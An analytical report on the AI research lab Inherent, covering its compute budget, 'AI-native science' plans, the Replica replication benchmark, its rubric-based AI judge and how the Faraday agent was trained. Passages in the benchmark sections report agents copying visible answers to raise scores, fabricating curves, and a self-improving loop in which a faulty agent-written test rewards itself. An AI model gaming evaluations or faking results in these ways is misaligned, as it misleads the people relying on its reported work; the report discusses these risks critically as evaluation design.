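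| Assumed price per H200 hour | Hours with lower pay | Hours with higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 19.8 million | 14.5 million |
| $3 | 13.2 million | 9.7 million |
| $5 | 7.9 million | 5.8 million |

If each H200 costs $3 an hour and staff earn the higher level of pay, Inherent could keep about 550 H200s running day and night for two years. This is an upper limit, because the lab also has to pay for other companies' AI models, data storage and legal advice.

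That is a great deal of computing for work like the August project. Inherent gave each attempt at a replication one seventh of an H200 for at most an hour. Each training step, or update to the Faraday agent's parameters, used 80 attempts. Training lasted at least 461 steps, and the first 461 involved 36,880 attempts, which used at most about 5,300 H200 hours. The AI judge graded each attempt three times, with the same share of a chip for up to ten minutes each time, which adds at most about 2,600 hours. At $3 an hour, these 461 steps would cost less than $24,000.

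The human experts who helped check the judge cost almost as much. Inherent paid them £150 for each set of attempts they ranked, so the 117 rankings came to £17,550, or about $23,600, before bonuses.

Other bills were probably larger. Inherent needed GPUs to train and run the 27-billion-parameter model, and it had to pay for the coding agent that Faraday directs. The judge used GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, and graded each of the 36,880 attempts three times. If each of those 110,640 grading sessions cost a dollar, grading alone would come to about $110,000. Inherent saved money on the coding agent by using a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, for most of the training.

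The budget looks much tighter if Inherent trains its agents on experiments at their original size. In a small test in August, it allowed each attempt up to eight hours on eight B300s, a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip. That is up to 64 GPU hours, about 450 times as many as an attempt in training. Repeating the 461 steps with every attempt at that limit would take about 2.4 million B300 hours. At an assumed $5 an hour, that would cost nearly $12 million, so the money left after salaries would pay for only two or three of these training runs.

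## The research plan announced in May 2026

Inherent and its investors call their plan "AI-native science". They have not defined the phrase precisely, but they use it for research organised around AI from the start, rather than research in existing laboratories that adopt AI tools. Tech.eu reported that Inherent had pledged to "write the playbook" for this kind of science. Danny Rimer, a partner at Index Ventures, described Faraday as "a reimagining of the scientific method from first principles".

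Inherent gave its reason for the plan in a June job advert, *Member of technical staff (ai for science)*, saying that new ideas are getting harder to find and breakthroughs are becoming more expensive. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Inherent is starting with AI research so that its agents speed up their own development, and it intends to move into other sciences later. According to Radical Ventures' summary of its interview with Tantum Collins, Inherent will enter those sciences through "design partnerships", in which an early user normally helps to shape the product. Inherent has avoided committing to a single field because it expects Faraday to learn how to make discoveries by working on a wide range of problems.

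The plan depends on three claims: that today's AI can't tell which questions are worth asking, that adding AI to an existing lab achieves little, and that a whole lab can improve itself recursively.

### Which questions are worth asking

Index Ventures argues that AI does well on clearly defined problems but struggles with discoveries nobody was looking for. Rimer, quoted in The Next Web, credited "open-ended curiosity" with producing penicillin, the microwave oven and the GPU. The histories of these inventions support this claim to different degrees.

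The history of penicillin supports him well, at least at the start. In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to find mould on one of his bacterial cultures and saw that the bacteria near it had dissolved. Many people would have thrown the dish away, but Fleming had already discovered lysozyme, a substance in tears that kills some bacteria, so he had reason to ask what the mould was producing. He could not purify enough of it to make a medicine. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley did that at Oxford more than a decade later, by working hard on a problem that was by then well defined.

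The microwave oven is an even better example. By the usual account, Percy Spencer was working on radar equipment at the American company Raytheon in 1945 when a sweet melted in his pocket. Others had noticed that the equipment gave off heat, but Spencer put popcorn kernels in front of it to see what would happen. Raytheon was selling a microwave oven within two years.

The GPU is a poor example of an unplanned invention, because its engineers were deliberately working on faster graphics, the kind of well-defined problem that Index Ventures thinks AI can already handle. Out of curiosity, researchers later tried the chips on other calculations.

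All three examples are also famous successes, and nobody keeps a list of the odd findings that led nowhere. The examples show that people sometimes find a valuable question by following up something odd, but Index Ventures offers little evidence that AI can do the same. Its claim that AIs "still can't learn on the fly" also goes too far. AdA and Kirsch's Transformer, which two of Inherent's founders had helped to build, both learned new tasks without any change to their parameters.

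Rosenberg included a more useful case in the news items below his May post. A language model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model built a regular grid of points in a higher dimension and projected it onto a flat surface. Erdős had supplied the question, so the result fits the claim that AI is better at answering questions than at coming up with them. But the mathematicians who checked the proof thought people had missed it partly because they expected the conjecture to be true. The model pursued a direction that experts had neglected, which is a small part of what Inherent wants.

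In June 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether AI scientists could infer new rules of nature or only recombine what they had seen in training. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, treated the question as unsettled in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026).

Training an AI to choose questions is difficult because the reward may come years later, or never. Fleming's question looked unpromising for most of the 1930s. Krenn, who leads the Artificial Scientist Lab at the University of Tübingen, and his co-authors argue for a research programme to turn aims such as curiosity, surprise and interest into objectives a computer can calculate. Each of these could go wrong as a training signal. For instance, a reward for surprise might teach an agent to run badly controlled experiments, because their results are hard to predict.

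For now, people choose the questions at Inherent too. The June advert includes "judiciously selecting research problems" in the new employee's job. i-SCOOP quotes Edward Hughes describing his ideal AI teammate as one that gets curious about something, runs its own experiments and comes back to ask what people think of the results.

### Rebuilding the lab around AI

In an introduction to its work, copied in F4 Fund's *Recursively self-improving to discover new knowledge*, Inherent blames "legacy labs" for holding back what AI could discover and for creating unnecessary ethical risks. Index Ventures makes the point more strongly, writing that AI added to old ways of working "can only ever yield incremental gains".

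Rosenberg and Collins both compare this to the arrival of electricity in factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, so they gained little. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. In the United States, the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison opened his first power stations.

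This history is a good reason to expect some benefits of AI to arrive only after laboratories reorganise. It is less encouraging for any one company that wants to work out the new arrangement first, because thousands of factories tried different layouts over decades, and the owners who waited could copy the ones that worked. Collins accepts that no one, including Inherent, yet knows what the equivalent of the redesigned factory will look like.

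Index Ventures' "only ever" is also too strong. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can replace months of work on a single protein, and biologists use it in laboratories that have hardly changed their organisation. A defender of Inherent could answer that AlphaFold speeds up one step and leaves the rest of a project, such as testing a drug in patients, as slow as before. That is fair, but the claim is then about whole projects, which have many causes of delay besides how a lab is organised.

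Inherent calls its approach "living within the experiment". According to Radical Ventures' summary, everyone at the company, including the founders, must accept that they may arrive on a Monday to find that reporting lines, decision-making or internal forecasting tools have changed. Faraday is supposed to act on ideas from meetings without waiting to be told. Inherent also wants to stop giving AI systems permissions designed for human users. Each system would have its own responsibilities, which people would review regularly and extend as they came to trust it.

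The company is hiring people to do this work. Fast AI Jobs' *Inherent Software Engineer Jobs* (2026) dates a listing for a technical post in "Factory Redesign" to 28 May, the week of the launch. Fast AI Jobs still listed the post in late October, by then alongside one for a "Talent Architect". In the June advert, the company asks scientists for "enthusiasm for experimental organizational design" as well as research experience.

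These are mostly statements of intent. Inherent has not described a particular change it tried, how long it lasted or how it affected the work. It would also be hard to learn much from such changes in a company of this size. If Inherent introduced a new way of choosing experiments in the same month that it hired two researchers and OpenAI released a better coding agent, nobody could tell which of the three was responsible for any increase in the lab's output. Using the old and new methods in alternate weeks would give a better comparison, but few changes to reporting lines are that easy to reverse.

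### A lab that improves itself

Radical Ventures says that Inherent applies recursive self-improvement to its research organisation as a whole, whereas most descriptions of the idea concern models. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, describes models that power an AI Scientist, which then builds better models. Inherent advertises for engineers who can get agents to run its computing clusters and to deploy, debug and repair themselves. In another advert, it calls the speed of this cycle "the whole game".

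One turn of the loop might begin with an agent that learns to restart failed training runs overnight. The researchers then finish more runs each week and use the results to train a better agent. That agent takes on another job, such as searching the literature, which frees the researchers to plan more experiments. Improvements outside the model, such as a faster literature search, therefore also help to produce the next agent.

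A formula from computing shows how far this could go. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. Let p be the share of a lab's working time that AI takes over, and let s be the number of times faster that AI does that work. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 60 days of that work ten times faster. Those 60 days shrink to 6 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 46 days and the lab runs about 2.2 times faster. These numbers are illustrative, because Inherent has not published its own values of p or s. The table gives the result for other values.

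| Share of work AI takes over | AI twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula is the best argument for Inherent's approach, but it also limits it. A lab in the first row gains very little by making its AI ten times faster, from 10 to 100. If it keeps the same AI and finds a way to hand over 90% of the work, its speed more than doubles. That is a reason to involve agents in meetings, recruitment and computer maintenance, as long as those jobs actually delay the research.

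The formula applies only if the project stays the same, but an agent with good judgement could relax the limit by dropping experiments that were never worth running. This is another reason the claim about questions matters. AI could also shorten the human part, for example by preparing clearer results for a meeting, and a lab that runs many projects at once may produce more even if each one takes just as long. However, some of the remaining 40 days may be spent waiting for a training run to finish, and that wait gets shorter only if the agent makes the run more efficient or the lab rents more chips.

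The formula also describes only one round of improvement. For the gains to build up, each new agent has to take over more of the work or do it faster, and if p stayed at 60%, the lab would never exceed 2.5 times its original speed. Inherent's premise that ideas are getting harder to find implies that each improvement will take more work than the last. If the next one takes 2.2 times as much work, a lab running 2.2 times faster will need just as long as before to reach it.

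Rosenberg expects the loop to be strong enough for Inherent to overtake better-funded labs, because those labs add AI to "workflows built for an earlier paradigm". He gave no measurements, and larger labs could copy any arrangement that worked. Radical Ventures, an investor in Inherent, announced an investment in another company, Discovery Loop, in August. The trade-press article *when intelligence learns to invent itself* places Discovery Loop in the same field as Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised $650 million, 13 times as much as Inherent. The article says of the field as a whole that "the loop is not closed".

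### Less legible science and human direction

Index Ventures expects AI-native science to be "messier, less legible, but capable of exceptional outcomes". It compares the scientists of the future to a choir conductor who nudges the singers towards a common sound. Hughes conducts choirs professionally. Inherent's June advert promises to preserve "human agency", which conflicts with Index's expectation of less legible science if people have to direct work they can't follow.

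Hughes's 2024 paper on open-endedness gave priority to human observers for this reason. Collins answers that better interfaces between people and AI will eventually make strange results understandable. He compares these results to the metal joints that design software produces, which are efficient but look nothing like what a person would draw.

The joints make his case look easier than it is. An engineer can find out whether a joint is strong enough by loading it in a machine until it breaks, without understanding why it has that shape. A new theory may take years to test, and no comparable test exists for a research question or a reporting structure.

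Checking also takes time, which reduces the speed-up. If people need ten days to check the AI's work in the 100-day project, the total rises from 46 days to 56 and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8. If the work is so hard to follow that checking takes 30 days, the speed-up is only 1.3. A lab under pressure to move faster would be tempted to check less.

That would be risky in a loop. *The Industrialization of Research*, an essay on large programmes of AI-driven science, raises concerns about both opaque AI-made theories and the build-up of systematic errors in closed loops. At Inherent, an agent might write a faulty test that overrates a certain kind of experiment. The lab would train the next agent to prefer such experiments, and the same test would then show an improvement. Inherent plans to give an agent more responsibility as people come to trust it, which is sensible but works only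 if those people can tell good work from bad.

### What the announcement left out

The launch essays and the job adverts contain few technical details. The main omissions were:

- the size and design of the model behind Faraday, and how Inherent would train it
- any test of whether Faraday chose good questions or made the lab faster
- the names of scientific partners or customers, although the June advert expects staff to work with both
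- the first field outside AI, where the advert allows for anything from computer simulations to experiments in automated laboratories
- a timetable
- which decisions people would always keep, and how they would stop an agent that went wrong

The June advert mentions "proprietary foundation models", which suggests Inherent had built its own. The only model it has described since is the Faraday agent, which it built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In August Falck and colleagues tested the agent on replication, but did not measure how well it chose questions or whether it made the lab faster.

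## The replication tasks and the AI judge that scores them

Replica is Inherent's set of 310 tasks for training and testing an agent on replication. In each task, the agent must recreate one results figure missing from a paper, and each attempt is scored. The tasks come from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 242 training tasks use papers about machine learning. The 68 held-out tasks use papers from 2012 onwards that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting, chemistry and materials research.

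### How a task is made

To make the tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images as well as text, looks through the main text of a paper for graphs of results and records each graph's caption. It then draws a box around one graph, and a language model checks the box and sends it back for correction if it is wrong. Software permanently deletes everything inside the box from the PDF. Someone at Inherent then inspects the task and discards it if part of the figure still shows, if the figure does not present results, or if the caption is the wrong one. Each paper supplies between 1 and 13 tasks, with a median of 2.

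The inspection missed some faults. Inherent corrected the captions in 17% of the tasks, but only in time for the last 24 of the Faraday agent's 659 training steps. The caption is the agent's main guide to what the missing figure showed, so an error in it could lead the agent to run the wrong experiment.

Inherent chose well-known papers because human experts would find them easier to judge. The results of such papers are also more likely to hold up than those of an average paper. Inherent's own researchers wrote some of them, including a 2021 paper on meta-learning by Louis Kirsch, and the company says it scored these the same way as the rest.

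More tasks would be easy to make. Inherent estimates that the papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year. But inspecting that many by hand would take 3,000 hours, even at five minutes each.

### What the agent may and may not do

The agent gets the paper with the figure removed, along with the figure's caption and a page of instructions. It has one hour and one-seventh of an H200, an Nvidia chip that can be split into up to seven parts. It also gets access to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because some of the papers study language models. By the end of the hour, it must save a graph and a written account of what it did. It must also save its work regularly so that the judge can look at earlier versions.

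Inherent sets these rules:

- The agent must not look up or download the original paper.
- It must not use existing code for that paper, although it can use standard software and code from other papers that the authors cite.
- It must not invent the data, or work out the curve from numbers elsewhere in the paper. It can use those numbers to check the result of a real experiment.
- It must write the paper's main new method itself.
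- It must run the experiment at full size if that fits within the hour. Otherwise it should run the most faithful smaller version it can, and explain what it changed.

The last rule matters more for some papers than others. One training task comes from the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. A figure in the paper shows that a small network learns about six times faster with one kind of artificial neuron than with another, which an agent can test in minutes. A held-out task comes from the paper on GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 chips, so an agent with one hour can only train a far smaller model.

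The agent has open internet access, so the rules work only if the judge detects violations. Inherent argues that removing the figure makes copying easier to detect, because an agent has to download the curve to copy it, and the download appears in the record.

### Papers that the models have already read

The models' original training data probably included many of these papers as they were before Inherent removed the figures. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let a model do well on a test by remembering the answer. Inherent accepts that it happened but does not think it is a problem, because the judge scores the process as well as the graph. Nobody recorded how the original researchers arrived at each figure, so no model can have learned that process.

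That is a good answer to the worry that an agent will redraw a curve from memory, but a weaker one when a paper's method is famous. Replica includes the papers that introduced Adam and dropout, which programmers have explained and rewritten many times. A model trained on those explanations has already seen the details that the papers leave out, but Inherent wants to train the skill of working them out. Every agent did worse on newer papers, and Falck and colleagues suggest this as one reason, along with the greater computing power that newer experiments need.

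*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation directly in a test based on astrophysics papers. Each model had to guess the answers without tools for running code, and the models got fewer than 9% right. Inherent reports no equivalent test, though it could have asked each model to draw the missing figures without running anything.

Another protection is to use papers newer than the models, but it does not last long. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench*, a replication test, at OpenAI from papers presented in 2024. They thought the models of early 2025 were too old to have learned the papers' published code, but warned that later models might learn it.

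### Why a program cannot check the answer

Some replication tests do not need a judge. In one task from Ye and colleagues, the agent must count the nearby stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. A program compares each of the agent's numbers with the published one and accepts it if the difference is within a tolerance that the paper's authors set. This works because the agent has the complete data and enough time to repeat the analysis at full size.

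A program that only compared the agent's graph with the original would not work for Replica. An agent that trains a network one-hundredth the size of the original should get different numbers even if it does everything right, so the program would mark down this honest result and reward a faked one. When Ye and colleagues left the answers visible in the papers, some agents copied them and scored at least 15% higher. Whoever scores a Replica task therefore has to look at how the agent got its graph.

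### How the judge works

Inherent splits the judging between two AI models. Claude Opus 4.7 uses the paper and a short set of general instructions to write a rubric for each task. Inherent hides the original figure from Claude so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claim rather than on details such as the range of an axis. The agent does not see the rubric during training, which makes it harder for the agent to aim for a high score instead of a good replication.

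Because the figure is hidden, Claude has to guess what it shows. For a 2002 paper on LSTM networks, which process sequences, Claude assumed that the missing figure compared two versions of the network because a later figure did, so it required both curves for full marks. If that guess was wrong, an agent could lose marks for leaving out a curve that the original figure didn't contain.

The judge itself is GPT-5.5, working in Codex. It can see the original figure and make allowances for a bad guess. It works in the same container as the agent did, where it finds the new graph, the code, the earlier versions and the full record of the attempt. It has ten minutes to investigate and can run code again, though not for long enough to repeat an hour's experiment. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five things:

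- visual fidelity, or how closely the graph resembles the original
- claim reproduction, or how well the results support the paper's claim
- implementation fidelity, or whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- experimental effort, or how well the agent used its time and computing power
- scientific integrity, or whether it followed the rules and did not cheat

The overall score is the average of the five scores, so an agent that scored 0 for integrity and 1 for everything else would still get 0.8. Faked data should lower other scores too, though this does not guarantee a low total. The LSTM rubric, for example, also gives 0 for claim reproduction to an agent that fabricates its curves. *RECLAIM* (2026), another test of whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers, reduces the whole score to zero for one serious breach of integrity.

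### One rubric in detail

Inherent published three of its rubrics, chosen at random. One is for a figure from a 2000 paper by the statisticians Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. The paper is about LogitBoost, which sorts data into two classes by combining many simple rules.

In this experiment each data point is a list of ten random numbers, x₁ to x₁₀. It belongs to one class if the sum of their squares is above a certain value, and to the other class if not. Each of LogitBoost's rules is a "stump", which checks whether one of the ten numbers is above a threshold and adds to or subtracts from a running total. The final total F decides the class. Because each stump uses only one number, F splits into ten separate functions:

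$$F(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{10}(x_{10})$$

The class depends on squares, so large positive and large negative numbers should have the same effect, and each function should be U-shaped, or an upside-down U if the class labels are swapped. The missing figure shows the ten functions in ten small panels, which should all look much the same. The rubric describes the following examples.

| | Score of 0 | Score of 0.5 | Score of 1 |
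|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | A different kind of graph, such as error over time | The wrong number of panels | Ten labelled panels, in any colours or layout |
| Claim reproduction | Flat or mismatched curves, with no comment | A faint U-shape, or one in only some panels | Ten similar U-shapes, or an honest note about small differences |
| Implementation fidelity | A different model and different data | The right data, but trees more complex than stumps, or an indirect way of drawing the curves | The right data and stumps, with each curve added up from the stumps that use that number |
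| Experimental effort | No figure, or an obviously broken first attempt | No example | Noisy curves checked and rerun, or a clean result at the first try |

The published rubrics have no section on integrity, so the judge presumably gets its instructions on that separately.

Most of this is sensible. An agent loses nothing for its choice of colours, and it can't get full marks for a handsome graph of the wrong thing. But the rubric contains a mathematical mistake. One of its examples of half-right implementation is an agent that draws each curve by varying one number and holding the other nine at zero. With stumps, this gives

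$$F(0,\dots,x_j,\dots,0)=f_j(x_j)+\sum_{k\neq j}f_k(0)$$

The sum on the right does not change as x_j varies, so the curve has the right shape and is only shifted up or down. If the judge followed the example, an otherwise perfect replication would score 0.9 instead of 1 because it used a valid method.

One mistake in three rubrics is weak evidence of how common mistakes are in the other 307, but this kind of mistake is to be expected. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, warns that AI-written rubrics carry systematic risks and that a bad enough rubric is worse than none. It also cites evidence that different models write noticeably different rubrics. Inherent used only Claude, so nobody knows whether another model's rubrics would have ranked the same attempts highest.

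### How consistent the judge is

Training depends on telling good attempts at a task from bad ones, so a judge that gives the same work 0.5 one day and 0.7 the next is a poor guide. To measure its judge's consistency, Inherent took 16 groups of eight rollouts from training and had the judge score each rollout eight times. A simpler judge did the same for comparison. Both judges were GPT-5.5, but the simpler one used the same general instructions for every task instead of a rubric.

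Let σ_R² be the variance, or spread, of the rollouts' true scores, and σ_J² the variance of the judge's random errors. Averaging m separate scores divides the second by m, so the share of the spread that is only noise is

$$\frac{\sigma_J^2/m}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_J^2/m}$$

If the judge's errors have 60% as much variance as the true scores, noise makes up 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 38%, of the total variance with one score per rollout. Averaging three scores per rollout reduces that to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. Inherent used three scores per rollout in the later part of training. The simpler judge needed eight to reach the same noise level, so by this formula its ratio of error variance to true-score variance was about 2.7 times as high.

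Other researchers have found similar benefits from rubrics and repeated scoring. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap models gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric, but their scores diverged without it. However, nearly all of this benefit came from the official exam answer in the rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) covers work closer to Inherent's, in research and coding. Even strong models made many errors when they checked this work against detailed rubrics. Taking a majority vote helped, but each extra vote helped less.

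A consistent judge can also be wrong. For example, a judge that always gave the longest write-up the highest score would be perfectly consistent. Averaging reduces random errors, but an error that the judge makes every time stays in the score, and training will push the agent towards whatever that error rewards.

### Whether human experts agree with it

To compare the judge with people, Inherent asked 19 experts, all with a doctorate in progress or completed, to rank six attempts at the same task from best to worst. Four attempts came from different stages of the Faraday agent's training, one from Claude and one from Codex, and the experts did not know which was which. They read the paper, saw the original figure and could look through each agent's code and the record of its work. They did not use the rubric. Inherent told them to focus on the science and trust their own judgement. The study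 produced 76 rankings across ten tasks from the training set.

To compare two rankings, Inherent used Kendall's tau (τ), which counts the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one expert ranks three attempts A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. They agree on two of the three pairs (A above B and A above C) and disagree on the third, so τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random ones average 0. The last column of the next table converts each τ into the share of pairs ranked in the same order, which is (1 + τ) ÷ 2 if there are no ties.

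| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and an expert | 0.15 | about 58% |

Inherent also separately examined the disputed pairs, which the two judges ranked in opposite orders by more than a small margin. The experts sided with the rubric judge on 63% of them. If the experts had no preference between the judges, a result at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time (p = 0.109). Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they treat a difference as real.

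Inherent reports these results under the heading "Rubric judge reliably captures human taste", which is far too strong. The rubric judge put about 60% of pairs in the same order as an expert, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Its lead over the simpler judge is small enough to be chance, especially with only ten tasks. Inherent acknowledges that the judge and the experts disagreed on several tasks.

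However, the way Inherent chose the tasks gives good reason to expect low numbers. It picked tasks on which its two judges disagreed most, because the others could not show which judge was better. When the judges rank a pair in opposite orders, an expert must agree with one and disagree with the other, so the two judges' agreement with experts on those pairs must average 50%, however good one of them is. Choosing tasks with many such pairs lowers the average for both judges, and both would probably do better on ordinary tasks.

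That explains the low scores, but Inherent did not measure agreement on tasks chosen at random, so the typical level of agreement is unknown. In a separate study, experts agreed with the judge much more often, but Inherent had selected attempts that the judge had rated far apart in quality.

The experts' low agreement with one another does not fully explain the judge's low agreement with them. Suppose that experts share a view of what makes a good replication and each departs from it through individual mistakes. A judge that captured the shared view perfectly would agree with an expert more often than two experts agree, since only the expert would be making mistakes. On these tasks, agreement was 0.30 between two experts but 0.19 between the rubric judge and an expert, so the judge was missing some of what the experts had in common.

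The judge and the experts may disagree because the judge gives a fifth of the marks to visual resemblance and another fifth to effort, while the experts could weigh everything as they liked. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler judge worked from instructions much like the experts' and agreed with them no better.

### How other replication tests differ

PaperBench is the best-known alternative. Starace and colleagues ask the agent to replicate all the main results of a paper from scratch, and they wrote the rubric for each paper with one of its authors. The 20 rubrics break the work into 8,316 requirements, such as training a particular model with the right settings. The judge passes or fails each one separately. The requirements form a tree, in which the score for each larger goal is a weighted average of the scores below it. If a goal has one requirement with a weight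 of 3 and another with a weight of 1, an agent that meets only the first gets 75% on that goal.

Each of these rubrics took several weeks. At two weeks a paper, the 100 papers in Replica would have taken one person nearly four years, so Inherent's AI rubrics make a large training set practical. They also lead to mistakes like the one about LogitBoost, which one of the paper's authors would probably have caught.

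PaperBench also has better protection against fake results. When the agent finishes, software moves its code to a clean machine and runs it again, and only results from this second run count. Starace and colleagues listed websites each agent was not allowed to use, searched its logs for them, and gave 10 of their 646 runs a score of zero. Inherent's judge has ten minutes and must rely mostly on the record.

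PaperBench's judge scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and guessing scored 0.49. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test for coding agents, also reports close agreement between AI and human graders. In both cases, people and AI applied the same rubric to narrow questions. The results show how well an AI can follow a rubric, but they don't show whether the rubric rewards good work. Inherent ran a harder and more useful test by comparing its scores with the free judgement of experts, though the result was weak.

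*VERITAS* (2026) is a tool for checking published research, not a set of tasks. Given a paper, its code or both, it extracts the paper's claims, runs the experiments and judges each claim against the results, giving important claims more weight in the final score. It also lists every fix it made to the code. This suits a reviewer who wants to know which claims the results support, but when VERITAS starts from the authors' code, it can repeat their mistakes.

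| | What the agent must replicate | Who writes the marking guide | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | One figure, usually at reduced size | An AI model | The average of five scores from an AI judge |
| PaperBench | A whole paper | Researchers, with one of its authors | A weighted share of the requirements that an AI judge passes |
| ReplicationBench | A paper's main numerical results | Researchers, with the paper's authors | An automatic check, mostly of numbers |
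| VERITAS | The claims it finds in a paper | The tool itself | A verdict on each claim, weighted by importance |

Replica gives partial credit, which is useful in training because an agent can learn from an attempt that is only slightly better than the rest. But an agent can also earn a respectable average without completing many replications. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. The best earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a much stricter system, which counts a result as replicated only if every required piece of evidence exists and passes outside checks.

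Nearly all the papers in Replica report results that Inherent trusts, so the tasks do not test whether an agent can discover that a paper is wrong. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, criticises earlier benchmarks for the same omission. Inherent's rubrics reward an agent for admitting that part of a result did not appear. But an agent that correctly showed a whole claim to be false would probably still lose marks, because its graph would not look like the original. Inherent acknowledges that a larger set of tasks would include some results that do not replicate, and would need a judge that can identify them.

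## How Faraday was trained

To build Faraday, Inherent trained a fairly small language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to plan experiments and check the results while OpenAI's much larger Codex writes the code. Inherent calls this arrangement "coding agent as a tool". Other researchers had already trained small models to call on larger ones, but Faraday's tool is a complete agent, which can open files, run programs and fix its own errors before it replies.

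### How the two models divide the work

Each attempt starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. In Inherent's prompt, the Faraday agent's job description begins with "You are a researcher, not a coder", and the agent is not allowed to write any code itself.

Codex works in the same folder as the Faraday agent, so it can open the paper, but it does not receive the task instructions or the Faraday agent's earlier reasoning. The Faraday agent has to put everything Codex needs into its request, including which chip is available and how much time is left. On the AlexNet task, which compares two kinds of artificial neuron, a good request might be to train one small network with each kind, record the error after every pass through the images and stop after eight minutes. If the Faraday agent doesn't mention the graphics chip, Codex may train the networks on an ordinary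 processor and run out of time.

The system prompt recommends that the Faraday agent send Codex many small requests, each for one clear result. If the agent asked for the whole experiment at once, it might find out only at the end that Codex had misunderstood the paper. Codex can also write only a limited number of tokens per attempt, so a wasted request leaves fewer for later ones. While a long job runs in the background, the Faraday agent can reread the paper or draft its account of the results.

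The Faraday agent seems to work only with text, since Inherent suggests moving to a base model that can also handle images as a future improvement. If so, the agent has to check a graph by reading the numbers behind it or asking Codex what the graph looks like.

Inherent exaggerates the difference in size in its August post by calling Codex "several orders of magnitude larger". The difference is a little over two orders of magnitude, according to the estimate cited in Inherent's own paper.

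### A plain harness

Inherent wanted the harness to be simple, to give the agent the same freedom as a human researcher, and to have only a few tools that current models would understand. The five tools edit, read, list and search files and run commands. Inherent copied their design from Codex's harness. The system prompt also describes commands for checking on or stopping a background job, but Inherent does not count these among the five.

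The harness keeps the whole attempt in the context window, in order from the instructions to the latest result. It never summarises older text when the window fills up, as many other harnesses do, so an overflow ends the attempt. The window holds 128,000 tokens during training. An attempt also ends if the model exceeds 16,000 tokens in one turn.

### Why Inherent trained the model instead of building a workflow

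Most systems for automated research get much of their skill from software that people write around a language model. In AlphaEvolve, people designed the evolutionary search that selects which programs to keep and alter. Google's AI co-scientist divides research among several agents with different jobs, such as proposing, criticising and ranking hypotheses.

Inherent accepts that this kind of specialisation has benefits, but calls such systems "somewhat brittle and reductive" because each agent can only do what its designers allowed for. For instance, an agent that can only output a ranking of hypotheses can't tell the other agents about a flaw it notices in the planned experiment. Inherent also argues from history that skills stored in a neural network's weights are more flexible in the long run than skills written as code. In machine translation, for example, systems that learned from translated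 texts replaced those built on hand-written grammar rules.

Some outside evidence counts against fixed workflows, but it is weak. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with six agents, each assigned to a stage of research. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. Among other problems, the agents drifted from the original plan when the work became difficult and lost context over long tasks. A single agent might have failed in the same ways, and four attempts without a comparison can't show whether the workflow caused the failures.

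Other evidence shows that the harness still matters a lot. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. GPT-5.4 did better in the OpenCode harness than in Codex or mini-SWE-agent. A lab that ignored its harness could therefore lose some of what it gained from training.

Inherent's own approach also does not fully follow its argument. In the system prompt, Inherent tells the agent to plan before it acts, delegate in small steps and leave time to finish, which is a simple workflow written by people. Inherent also leaves open using a more elaborate harness during training to produce better attempts for the Faraday agent to learn from.

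Storing the skill in weights also makes it harder to upgrade the base model. A lab with a hand-built workflow can switch to a new language model within days. Inherent can easily replace Codex, but to replace Qwen3.6-27B with a better base model, it has to repeat the training.

### From eight scores to an update

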